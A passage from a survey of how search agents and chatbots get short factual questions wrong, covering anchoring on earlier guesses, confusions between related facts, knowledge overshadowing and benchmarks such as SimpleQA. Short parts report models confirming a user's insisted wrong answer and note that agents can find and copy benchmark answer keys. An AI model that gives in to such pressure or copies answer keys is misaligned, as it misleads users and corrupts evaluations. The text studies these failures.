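Whether the prompt described the fruitless work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference, so attachment to its own effort seems an unlikely explanation. The contents of the history are enough to hinder an agent, and a guess that an agent writes into its reasoning becomes part of that history.

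In an exploratory test, the researchers also gave agents a chance to reach a dead end by themselves. They rigged the first five searches to favour the dead end and left later ones alone. Many agents stopped before their sixth search. Only 12.5% of Qwen3-Next's runs reached it, but nearly all of those then switched away from the dead end.

### Replaying a model's own mistake

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used wrong answers that models had really produced from memory. They gave four open-weight models the questions in BrowseComp-Plus with no documents and kept those that a model answered wrongly without abstaining. That left between 285 and 542 questions per model. The researchers then asked the questions again with the wrong answer written into the conversation, using one of three wordings:

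- **Hedged:** the model's earlier turn gives the answer as its best guess and adds that it isn't sure.
- **Confident:** the model's earlier turn simply states the answer.
- **Insisting:** the user claims to be certain of the answer and asks the model to confirm it.

A fourth version left the wrong answer out. The researchers combined each version with four levels of evidence, and no model could search for more:

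- **None:** no documents.
- **Neutral:** passages likely to be on the topic that contain neither the gold answer nor the wrong one.
- **Partial:** passages from documents labelled as evidence, but without the gold answer.
- **Complete:** passages from all the evidence documents, including the gold answer.

Each model was tested on questions it had answered wrongly from memory. Given complete evidence and no reminder of the old answer, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b answered between 93% and 97% of their questions correctly, and Nemotron 3 Nano answered 73.2%. An earlier answer therefore rarely kept the first three models from using the evidence when it wasn't repeated to them. Some of the earlier answers may not have been very settled, however, because the researchers asked each closed-book question only once.

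The next table shows what happened when the old answer was in the conversation. Every version used the same passages, so differences in retrieval cannot explain the changes.

| Model | Change in accuracy, confident (points) | Change in accuracy, insisting (points) | Repeated the wrong answer, confident (%) | Repeated the wrong answer, insisting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 | 27.5 | 49.1 |
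| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Nemotron is the clear exception. A confident earlier answer made it lose 102 correct responses and gain 18, out of 523. When the user insisted, it repeated its earlier mistake almost half the time, even though the passages it had just received contained the right answer.

The user's insistence also made gpt-oss lose correct answers, but of the 67 it lost, 34 became abstentions and only 19 became the wrong answer the user wanted confirmed. Some of those abstentions may just be refusals to confirm a claim. The insisting version changes the speaker, the strength of the wording and the request at once, so its larger losses can't be attributed to any one of them.

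Even "complete" evidence may have been hard to use, because the passages had to contain the gold answer but didn't have to prove every step towards it. In a smaller study, Pagadala and colleagues supplied excerpts that another model had judged sufficient to settle the question. Five models, including Nemotron, saw these excerpts after a hedged wrong answer or with no earlier answer, and none repeated the wrong answer in 180 responses. An extension with more questions found one case in 132. Nemotron had repeated a hedged answer in 7.5% of responses in the main study, so clearer evidence may help it. The smaller study didn't test the confident wording, which had been more harmful.

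The old answer had much more influence when the passages didn't settle the question. Given neutral passages and a confident earlier answer, models repeated the mistake in 37.9% (Qwen3.5) to 88.9% (Nemotron) of responses. With neutral passages and no earlier answer, Gemma abstained on 383 questions. When it also received a confident earlier answer, it still abstained on 190 of those questions but gave the old wrong answer on 160. Models repeated the mistake less often when they had partial evidence, but they still did so.

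This result seems to conflict with *LiveBrowseComp*, where agents mostly lost their correct answers once the researchers removed the evidence. Those agents had to rely on memory, however, while Pagadala and colleagues put the old answer in the conversation. The studies also used different models and tasks. Still, it is reasonable to suspect that a written guess does more harm than an unwritten one, especially when the search has found nothing useful.

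### When the agent has to find the page

Pagadala and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool and 100 of the questions. Each search listed five results with short previews, and a model could search and open pages for up to 20 rounds. In the main comparison, a hedged wrong answer came before the search. This was usually the model's own answer, but if the model had never produced a wrong one, the researchers used an answer from a similar question.

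The share of final answers that gave the planted wrong answer rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy fell from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 but rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. These accuracy changes are hard to interpret, since repeating Qwen3.5's runs moved its accuracy by 4 points. But they suggest that the planted answer mostly replaced other failures rather than correct answers.

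There was little sign that it redirected the search. The researchers compared the first 50 pages that Qwen3.5 retrieved in different runs, using the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (pages in both runs) / (pages in either run)

The distance between two runs is 0% when they retrieve the same pages and 100% when they share none. It averaged 63.87% between a run with the wrong answer and a run without it, and 63.77% between two runs without it. Qwen3.5's queries included the candidate's name more often, by 9 points, but the retrieved pages differed about as much as they did between two runs without the wrong answer.

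That is very different from GPT-5.6 Luna's results in the fictional worlds. The models and search tools differ, and Luna's hypothesis came from a user. A single name can strongly affect a keyword search over two dozen documents, while Pagadala and colleagues used a dense retriever on about 100,000. Large effects on queries in a small artificial world may not carry over to a realistic collection.

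Who proposes the wrong answer may matter less than the results from the fictional worlds suggest. In these longer searches, agents adopted the wrong candidate in 20.3% of runs when a user proposed it and 14.7% when it appeared as the agent's own earlier guess. But the two versions were worded differently, and with identical wording the average difference disappeared. Qwen3.5 followed the user 7 percentage points more often than its own earlier turn, and Nemotron showed the reverse difference by the same amount.

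Qwen3.5 and Nemotron failed at different points when they ended up with the wrong candidate. Qwen3.5 did this in ten runs. Eight of those runs had the gold page in their results, but the agent opened it in only three. Nemotron ended up with the wrong candidate in 21 runs and didn't retrieve the gold page in any of them.

Returning more results did not solve either problem. When the researchers raised the number of results per search from five to 20, the share of gold documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points. But the agents did not open gold pages any more often, and their accuracy rose by only an estimated 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

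In a further experiment, Pagadala and colleagues placed the gold page first in the agent's first list of results in some runs. They used 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, each with and without the wrong answer in the conversation. Even with the gold page first, agents opened a source with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs, depending on the model and whether the wrong answer was present. Compared with an ordinary search, this placement raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22.0 points. Nemotron's estimated gain of 10.0 points was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

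*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), which collects real Google results and labels the conflicts among them, reports that Google's short excerpts of web pages often omit the context needed to resolve a conflict. For the bridge question, an excerpt might include 1934 but omit the sentence about the opening.

In other runs, the researchers put the decisive passage directly into the agent's input before it searched. This raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage. Once Qwen3.5 had the decisive passage, its earlier wrong answer made little difference: it answered correctly in 23 of 25 runs without that answer in the conversation and in 21 of 25 with it.

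Nemotron's main problem was failing to stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start, searched until it reached its limit and then returned nothing, even when asked for a final answer without tools. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave an answer that the scoring program could read. A low score after contradictory evidence can therefore mean that the agent never answered, rather than that it kept its original guess.

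Scoring errors can create an apparent effect. In a synthetic test of a small model, Pagadala and colleagues first measured a drop in accuracy from 38.5% to zero when a wrong earlier answer was present. But the model had given the correct answer in all 800 responses. It had often added a source marker after the answer, as the prompt requested, and the scoring program treated the marker as part of the answer, so it scored those responses as wrong. The model added the marker more often when the wrong earlier answer was present.

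### When memory is right and the documents are wrong

Abandoning a guess when a document contradicts it is only useful if the document is right. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search tool of twelve systems with a simulator. Each time a system searched, a language model wrote one document to match the query, and the researchers controlled whether the document was accurate, was relevant and looked trustworthy. In the harshest test of accuracy, every document contained severe factual errors.

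When given false documents, GPT-5-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, still answered 60% of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly. It answered 65.5% correctly with no search tool, so the false documents did fairly little damage. The twelve systems averaged 34% correct on HotpotQA and 0.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, where none of the systems tested had scored above 2% without search. Rousseau and colleagues conclude that the correct HotpotQA answers came largely from parametric knowledge.

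In those cases, the agent was right to keep its first-pass answer. The test may make this look easier than it usually is, since people who checked a sample of the documents found some of the errors easy to recognise. HotpotQA is also old enough that models have probably seen its source material in training, so an agent that ignores false documents on a familiar question may be repeating a memorised answer rather than judging the evidence well.

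An agent that can't answer from memory should abstain when its documents are unreliable, but the systems differed greatly in how often they did. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at its low reasoning setting abstained in 45% of runs across both sets of questions. Search-R1, a smaller agent trained to search, never abstained and gave a wrong answer in 89.5%. Some systems rejected irrelevant documents more easily than false ones. SpiqaDR, another small agent, abstained in 38% of runs with irrelevant documents but only 15% with false ones.

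Whether to trust memory or the document depends on how reliable each one is for the question at hand. Let p be the chance that the model's remembered answer is right and r the chance that the document is right. If their errors are independent and they give different answers, the odds that memory is right and the document wrong, rather than the reverse, are

p(1 − r) : r(1 − p)

The document should be trusted over the model's guess when r, the document's chance of being right, is greater than p, the guess's chance. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about the year the Alder Bridge opened and a newspaper report is 90% likely to be right. If they disagree and one of them is right, the newspaper is almost four times as likely to be correct (0.27 to 0.07). In the harshest *DeepStress* condition, r is close to zero, so the model should keep its guess even if its memory is poor.

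In most of these experiments, the researchers decide in advance which source will be right. Pagadala and colleagues selected questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory, so a model that always copied the document would do well. Such a model would fail every time in the test by Luo and colleagues, who selected questions that models could answer correctly and supplied false documents. Neither test alone shows whether a model can tell when to change its answer.

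*ClashEval* (2024) covers both cases. Six models kept their wrong remembered answer between 4% and 7% of the time when only the document was right. The models differed much more when only memory was right, with Claude Opus keeping its correct answer 58.5% of the time and GPT-4o 32.7%. Both followed a correct document about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus kept more of its correct answers without keeping more of its wrong ones.

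## Why are related relations, milestones and dates confused?

Researchers write a simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and value, such as (Alder Bridge, opened in, 1934). A short-form factual question supplies the subject and the relation and asks for the value. A system makes a wrong-relation error when it answers with a value v for which

(subject, relation in the question, v) is false, but
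(subject, some other relation, v) is true.

For the bridge, v is 1933 and the other relation is "completed in". Giving the opening year of a different bridge would be another kind of error, because the subject would be wrong. The definition is loose, because almost any year is true of a bridge under some relation, such as "repainted in". The label is useful only when the two relations are close enough that a person might also confuse them.

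### Common kinds

| What gets mixed up | Question | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of one event | In what year did Hamburg's Elbphilharmonie concert hall hold its opening concert? | 2017 | 2016, when builders finished it |
| Neighbouring roles | Who founded New York's Museum of Modern Art? | Lillie Bliss, Mary Quinn Sullivan and Abby Aldrich Rockefeller | Alfred Barr, its first director |
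| Neighbouring places | In which city was Bob Dylan born? | Duluth | Hibbing, where he grew up |
| A period and its start | In which years did the United States have national Prohibition? | 1920 to 1933 | 1920, when it began |
| A current and an outdated value | What was Harvey AI's valuation at its F round of funding? | $8 billion | About $3 billion, at its earlier Series D round |

The first four rows pair facts that a system could easily swap, and the last row shows an actual mistake by an agent. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) tested commercial agents on 94 tasks from seven companies, including research on AI start-ups. When a task called for details of the Series F round at Harvey AI, which makes software for lawyers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave figures from the Series D round. It reported without hedging that the company had raised about $300 million, when the Series F round had raised $160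 million.

Agents in the same study also mixed up measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right research paper but gave the accuracy reported for one mathematics benchmark (43.3%) instead of the average accuracy (62.1%). When start-ups' presentations listed registered users, monthly active users and core users, models confused the categories. In all these cases the number was real and belonged to the right subject, so checking only that it appeared in a source would not have revealed the error.

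### Why the wrong value comes to mind

The answer to "In what year did the Alder Bridge open?" has to concern both the bridge and its opening. A model that gives much more weight to the bridge than to the opening will produce whichever year it most strongly associates with the bridge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this effect "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They found that models blend facts in this way even when every statement in their training data is true. A model could therefore guess 1933 even if it had never read a page that gave the wrong opening year.

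A follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer". To measure what makes the effect stronger, the researchers trained language models from scratch on artificial sentences. These came in a common set and a rare set, which shared most of their words but led to different answers. For instance, "Happy New" leads to "Year", while the rarer "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day".

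They measured overshadowing with the ratio

R = HR / RR

RR is how often the model gives the common answer to a prompt from the common set, where it is correct. HR is how often it gives that same answer to a prompt from the rare set, where it is wrong. Suppose a model answers 1933 to 95% of prompts about the bridge's completion and to 38% of prompts about its opening. R is then HR / RR = 0.38 / 0.95 = 0.4.

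The researchers varied the ratio of common to rare sentences, P, from 2:1 to 100:1. R rose with the logarithm of P:

R = α · log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in the imbalance adds the same amount to R, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 does as much harm as going from 10:1 to 100:1.

R also rose with the logarithm of the prompt's relative length:

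L = (length of the shared words + length of the distinguishing words) / length of the distinguishing words

If each word counts as one token, "The Alder Bridge opened in" has an L of 5, because only "opened" distinguishes it from a prompt about when the bridge was completed. "The Alder Bridge, a steel arch over the river, opened in" has an L of 11. A longer description of the subject therefore makes the one word that states the relation easier to miss.

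Larger models showed more overshadowing. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because larger models compress what they learn more efficiently and fold rare facts into common patterns. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for the models in today's search agents.

The experiment differs from the bridge example in two ways. Zhang and colleagues drew the words of the artificial sentences at random, so the models could not use their meaning. The common set also contained many different prompts with the same answer, rather than one fact repeated many times. The closest equivalent for the bridge would be training text in which "completed", "finished" and "built" all lead to 1933 and only "opened" leads to 1934. But the researchers also fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language, including questions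 about times and places, and found the same logarithmic pattern.

If overshadowing is the cause, models should tend to answer with whichever fact people write about more. For an obscure bridge, that may be the completion year listed in an engineering register. For a famous concert hall, it is probably the opening date, so a model would be more likely to get a question about the hall's completion wrong.

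To detect overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues hide a word in the prompt and compare the model's predictions with and without it. If hiding "opened" barely changes the predicted year, the model was barely using that word. Their 2025 method then adjusts the predictions to give the neglected word more influence. It improved results by 27.9% on their overshadowing test, 13.1% on MemoTrap, which asks for familiar phrases with unfamiliar endings, and 18.3% on NQ-Swap, whose passages contain a substituted answer. The 2024 version predicted overshadowing errors with an F1 score of up to 82%. (F1 combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of errors that were caught.) Both versions need the model's probabilities for each possible next word, which many commercial systems don't provide.

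### Confusing relations in a text

A model can also mix up relations while reading. Jourlin (2026), in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, used a small version of Gemma 4 to extract triples from documents, with a list of 96 possible relations. A manual review of 50 of its errors found that the model confused the time something started with the time it came into existence or with a date of birth. It also gave Rhône as Lyon's country, when Rhône is the administrative area that contains the city.

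Jourlin doesn't report how often each confusion occurred, and his scoring hides some of them. After studying an early version's mistakes on 500 relations, he sorted similar relations into 25 groups and counted any answer from the right group as correct. He estimates that this changed about 150 errors into correct answers. Some groups contain real synonyms, but one contains "spouse", "mother" and "father". The system's final F1 score of 0.70 therefore overstates how well it can tell similar relations apart.

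Large models rarely make this mistake when the relation is spelled out for them. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine open-weight models triples about Czech and Slovak topics and asked them to write the same facts as sentences. The two largest models put a wrong relation between the right subject and value in 0.7% to 1.3% of their outputs, while the three smallest did so in about 4% to 6%. (A language model did the counting.)

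The researchers had made some of the triples false to see whether the models would fall back on what they remembered. False triples lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5. Models did sometimes fall back on memory, though. For example, when a triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620.

A large model that receives the labelled fact (Alder Bridge, opened in, 1934) will almost always report it correctly. Web pages are harder because they don't label their facts, so the model has to work out which year belongs to which event.

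Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *STRESSEVAL* that models can fail at this even with no memory of the subject. They took questions that GPT-5.2 had answered wrongly despite having enough information, and wrote new ones with the same difficulty about invented people and things. Each question came with a source containing the answer and a distractor that would look right to a model that skipped a step. For example, one question was which of two plans is cheaper per month, when one of the prices was per year. Ten models correctly answered only 13.9% to 27.6% of the text-based questions.

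Those scores are low partly because the researchers started from known failures, so the scores don't measure how often models make such mistakes in normal use. But models could not have learned facts about the invented subjects in training, so a recalled first answer could not have caused the errors. A model can pick the wrong one of two nearby values simply because both are present.

### Why a search can seem to confirm the wrong year

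An agent that guesses 1933 might check only whether a search result contains both "Alder Bridge" and "1933". Pages about the bridge's completion pass this check because it doesn't test how the bridge and the year are related.

These four sentences could all appear on accurate pages:

| Sentence | Contains the bridge and 1933? | What it shows about the opening |
|---|---|---|
| "Builders completed the Alder Bridge in 1933." | Yes | Nothing definite |
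| "The Alder Bridge (1933) is a steel arch." | Yes | Nothing definite |
| "The first cars crossed the Alder Bridge when it opened in May 1934." | No | It opened in 1934 |
| "Finished in 1933, the Alder Bridge stayed closed to traffic until the following spring." | Yes | It opened in 1934 |

The third sentence answers the question most directly, but it fails the check because it doesn't contain "1933". An agent that looks only for support for its guess could discard the best evidence. The fourth sentence passes the check even though it contradicts the guess. It also doesn't contain "1934", so a program that searched the page for the right answer would miss it as well.

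The second sentence is probably the most misleading. Encyclopedias and lists often put a year in brackets after a building's name without explaining what happened that year. A model that already favours 1933 as the opening year can take the bracketed year to mean the opening, and nothing in the sentence rules that out.

A better check is whether the passage supports the whole triple. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses such a check to measure how much of what models state about 10,000 subjects is true. For each triple, the system retrieves ten short passages, and a language model judges whether they support the triple, contradict it or do neither. The model should judge that "Builders completed the Alder Bridge in 1933" neither supports nor contradicts (Alder Bridge, opened in, 1933).

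Giordano and Razniewski tested the check on triples extracted from Wikipedia, and it accepted 91.5% of them. When they replaced each value with one from a different subject under the same relation, it accepted only 2.2%. These results don't show that the check can catch wrong-relation errors. Another bridge's opening year usually appears nowhere in the passages about the Alder Bridge, so a simple co-occurrence check would also reject most of the altered triples. A harder test would swap values between two relations of the same subject, for example by pairing "opened in" with the year the Alder Bridge was completed.

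### Six chatbots and the news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, give the most detailed count of how chatbots with web search go wrong on short factual questions. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they generated five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News articles in six languages. Six such chatbots answered all 2,100 questions, with accuracy ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. On a separate day's questions, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer without options.

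Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors into eight categories:

| Category | Share of errors (%) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8 | The chatbot found no relevant material, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7 | It found a relevant source that gave different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2 | It had the right information but gave a malformed answer |
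| Inference override | 8.2 | It replaced the evidence with its own reasoning or prior belief |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5 | It attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3 | It misread the correct source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8 | It mixed up times or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5 | It lost a qualifier, such as "proposed" instead of "enacted" |

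In source divergence, the chatbot faithfully reports a source that answers a slightly different question. For example, it might give a country's crude oil imports when asked for its total imports. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong" because they agree with the evidence the chatbot consulted. They describe the underlying problem as a failure of "evidence binding", which means tying an answer to the exact statement the question calls for. A chatbot that reads "Builders completed the Alder Bridge in 1933" and answers 1933 has bound its answer to the wrong statement.

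The categories don't give a rate for wrong-relation errors, which could fall under several of them. The 1.8% for temporal misalignment is probably too low even for mistakes about time, because Suzgun and colleagues found many such mistakes within source divergence. For instance, chatbots confused the date of an event with the date of publication, and the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it. But the 32.7% for source divergence would be far too high, since that category also includes sources that disagree about the same relation. In one case, an English-language source put Indians at 10% of the world's merchant sailors and the BBC's Hindi article put them at 7%.

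The sorting is also approximate. All three language models assigned the same category to only 54.5% of errors, although at least two matched on 90.6%.

A model can include the correct fact in its response and still answer with a closely related one. One question asked for the size of the land grant that Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a formerly enslaved woman, administered in Florida from 1813. According to the BBC, it was about 2 hectares, or 5 acres. Grok 4 mentioned that she had received 5 acres in 1813, but then described a further grant of 350 acres as a reward for helping the Spanish, and gave 350 acres as its answer.

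Another question was when a town councillor in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had been able to confirm that his wife was safe after a school shooting. He confirmed it after 17:00, but Gemini 3 Pro didn't find that time. Instead, it estimated when police had evacuated the school and gave that time, 15:30, as its answer, confusing two stages of the same event.

The reference answer can contain the confusion too. One question asked how many people had watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl, and the reference answer, from a BBC article, was 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million and explained that 125 million was the average audience for the game itself. It also cited a lower estimate for the show, 128.2 million, so its choice may well have been wrong. But the reference answer seems to be the figure for the game, so a chatbot that made the same mistake as the article would have been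 marked correct.

### Did the guess or the search engine choose the nearby fact?

A system could reach the completion page in two ways. A prior guess of 1933 could steer the model's searches and reading towards it. Or a model with no guess could search for the opening year, get the completion page as the first result, and take the date from it. That page may come first because the retriever ranks familiar answers higher. In both cases, the user sees 1933 and a link to the same accurate page.

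The BBC News study can't distinguish these processes. Suzgun and colleagues attribute more than 70% of errors to retrieval, but they acknowledge that the chatbot itself writes the queries and selects the sources. When they found that chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English pages, they listed four possible reasons: more English coverage, bias in the training data, the search engine's ranking and the wording of the queries. Separating these reasons would require access to the companies' search systems. The AlphaEval results have the same limitation, since an agent could have taken Harvey AI's old valuation from memory or from an old web page.

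Inference override accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10% of each other chatbot's errors. This category seems to cover prior guesses, but it also covers reasoning that a chatbot did after reading its sources. If a guess led a chatbot to the wrong page, the error would probably count as source divergence instead, because the chatbot would have reported that page faithfully.

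Suzgun and colleagues also noticed that chatbots from all four companies tended to make similar substitutions on Hindi questions. They interpret this as a sign of a shared weakness in retrieval. That is plausible, but models trained on much of the same web text could also make the same wrong guesses.

The researchers also ran the chatbots without web search on the questions from the US and Canada, and they answered 51% to 61% of them correctly. If a chatbot tended to choose the same wrong option with and without search, a prior guess would become a more likely explanation. This wouldn't prove it, because a misleading fact can be prominent in both the training data and the search results.

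Controlled experiments can isolate parts of the process. The overshadowing experiments show how a wrong guess can form without any search, but not what a search agent does with it. Avigad and colleagues' tests of retrievers can detect a ranking bias because no answering model is involved. STRESSEVAL rules out memory of the subject as a cause of error, which leaves the difficulty of reading. Pagadala and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of the guess, because they varied it while keeping the passages the same. But their results combine wrong answers of every kind, so they don't show whether a guess is harder to correct when it is the right answer for a related relation.

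An experiment on wrong-relation errors would need to vary the guess and the search results separately. For the bridge question, some runs would start with a guess of 1933, some with an unrelated guess such as 1920 and some with no guess. In each group, half the runs would list the completion page first and half the opening report. Suppose that, with no guess, the model answers 1933 in 10% of runs when the opening report comes first and in 30% when the completion page does. The order of the results would explain that 20-point difference. If, with the completion page first, a guess of 1933 raised the rate from 30% to 45% and a guess of 1920 left it unchanged, the extra 15 points would come from the guess of 1933.

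## How do these errors show up in short-form factual question answering?

A short-form factual question has one correct value, so a program can easily mark thousands of answers. But the mark doesn't show how a system reached its answer. For the Alder Bridge, an answer of 1933 scores zero whatever caused the error, and a system that answers correctly may have read the opening report or just repeated a lucky guess.

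### How people write and mark the questions

For SimpleQA, one annotator wrote each question and linked to a page that supported the answer. A second annotator answered it without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers agreed and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites. The question writer also checked four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use the question only if at least one response was wrong. SimpleQA therefore probably contains an unusually large share of facts that models get wrong. This makes it useful for detecting anchoring, but its error rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

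Dates make up 32.8% of the answers, people 24.1% and numbers 15.3%. One question asks when the US record industry's trade body certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* as Gold. A system that gave the album's release date would be making a wrong-relation error, but it would get the same mark as a system that gave a random date.

A language model does the marking. It marks a response "correct" if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, "incorrect" if anything contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, and "not attempted" otherwise. The usual summary score is

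F = 2ca / (c + a)

where c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share answered correctly among those attempted. Wei and colleagues point out that a model scoring below 50% can raise F by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. They suggest subtracting p points for each wrong answer instead. A guess with probability q of being right then adds q − p(1 − q) points on average, so with p = 9, guessing pays only when q is above 0.9.

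In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions, partly by thinning out groups of similar ones, such as 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Some of these asked when a municipality was "founded" and others when it was "created", which can be different events. They also removed 101 questions with non-numeric answers because the wording was ambiguous or the sources pointed to different answers. This makes the scores more reliable, but it may also remove some of the questions on which people and websites confuse neighbouring events. Dates make up 22% of the answers in the new set, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*.

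The new marking rules apply only to the part of a response that answers the question. "Finished in 1933 and opened in 1934" would count as correct for the Alder Bridge. "Either 1933 or 1934" would count as not attempted, because it gives two possible answers instead of one.

### Scores from memory and with search

The 2024 scores are now out of date. Without search, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and o1-preview, the best of the eight models tested, answered 42.7%. In 2025, Haas and colleagues measured 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50.9% for GPT-5 on SimpleQA Verified. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

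Haas and colleagues report that performance is nearly perfect when models can use search and other tools, though they don't give a figure. From memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 44% of the questions wrongly. If a model like that becomes nearly perfect with search, it must correct almost all of its wrong answers. This is good evidence that anchoring is uncommon on questions with clear sources.

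A search can find the benchmark itself. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore blocked Hugging Face pages containing reference answers while testing search agents. An agent that abandons its guess to copy an answer key hasn't shown that it can weigh ordinary evidence.

A different Google benchmark, FACTS, has separate sets of questions for memory and search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, and Claude 4.5 Opus at 30.6% and 73.2%. Because the questions differ, the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure how much search helped.

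A low score from memory can also mean that a model declined to answer. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. This wording helps researchers find out which answer a model leans towards, but it may also prompt guesses the model would not otherwise have formed.

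Recent models still differ in how readily they guess. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. GPT-6 Astra therefore states fewer errors that could mislead a later search.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested them for the *New York Times*, which reported the results in *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* (2026). Oumi entered SimpleQA questions into Google, recorded the overviews and collected the passages they linked to. It used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer was correct, and its own model to judge whether the linked passages supported each claim.

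Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that accuracy on the 4,326 searches rose from 85% in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, to 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that about 54% of overviews were both correct and fully supported in October, and about 40% in February. Oumi's own figure for February is 39%.

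The data don't establish that Gemini 3 answered more often from memory and added links afterwards. Oumi required support for every claim in an overview, so one unsupported detail was enough for it to fail. Longer, more detailed answers could therefore have raised the unsupported share. Oumi also couldn't see which text Google had given to Gemini. The model may have used other parts of a linked page, or pages that the overview didn't link to.

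Four of the errors show how little the final answer reveals:

| Question | What Google did |
|---|---|
| When did Bob Marley's home become a museum? | It answered 1987. The correct year was 1986. |
| How old was the baseball player Dick Drago when he died? | It gave the correct age but the wrong date of death. |
| Which river is west of Goldsboro, North Carolina? | It answered the Neuse River instead of the Little River. |
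| Was Yo-Yo Ma inducted into the Classical Music Hall of Fame? | It linked to the organisation's website but reported no record of his induction. |

For the Marley question, Google linked to a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page, which contained conflicting information, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Gemini may have drawn 1987 from its training and kept it, taken the year from a page, or confused two stages in the museum's history. Nobody outside Google can tell which happened.

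The Goldsboro answer resembles a wrong-relation error, because the Neuse does flow past the city. The Decoder reports that Google found the right tourism page and misread it. A model that associated Goldsboro with the better-known river might misread the page this way, but so might a model with no prior guess.

A marker would count Dick Drago's age as correct because they would look only at the number of years. Any date of death within a whole year would give the same age, so a correct age doesn't show that the system had the right date. A test of short answers can therefore miss date errors in the surrounding text.

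Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people usually search for, and told Oumi that it prefers SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned version. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. But those are the models' benchmark scores, and Oumi didn't repeat its test of AI Overviews on the cleaned set.

The objection about typical searches is sound. Search Engine Land estimated that Google may give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour by applying the error rate to more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions and that every search produces an overview. Faulty reference answers matter less. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have a problem. If that estimate is right, these problems could account for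 at most about a third of February's 9% error rate. They also can't explain why support from the linked pages got worse.

The Decoder also reports that Google can produce different overviews for identical searches made seconds apart, so a single wrong overview doesn't show that the system has a settled wrong answer.

### Questions that make searches misleading

SimpleQA mostly tests facts that a good search can settle. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which search results conflict or don't help. More than half require telling apart similar people, things or events. The hardest 111 of the 254 questions in its Seal-Hard set form Seal-0, on which several models, including GPT-4.1, failed every time in 10 to 15 attempts.

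The table shows accuracy on Seal-Hard. OpenAI's models used ChatGPT's built-in search, while the researchers put Google results directly into the input of the other two models.

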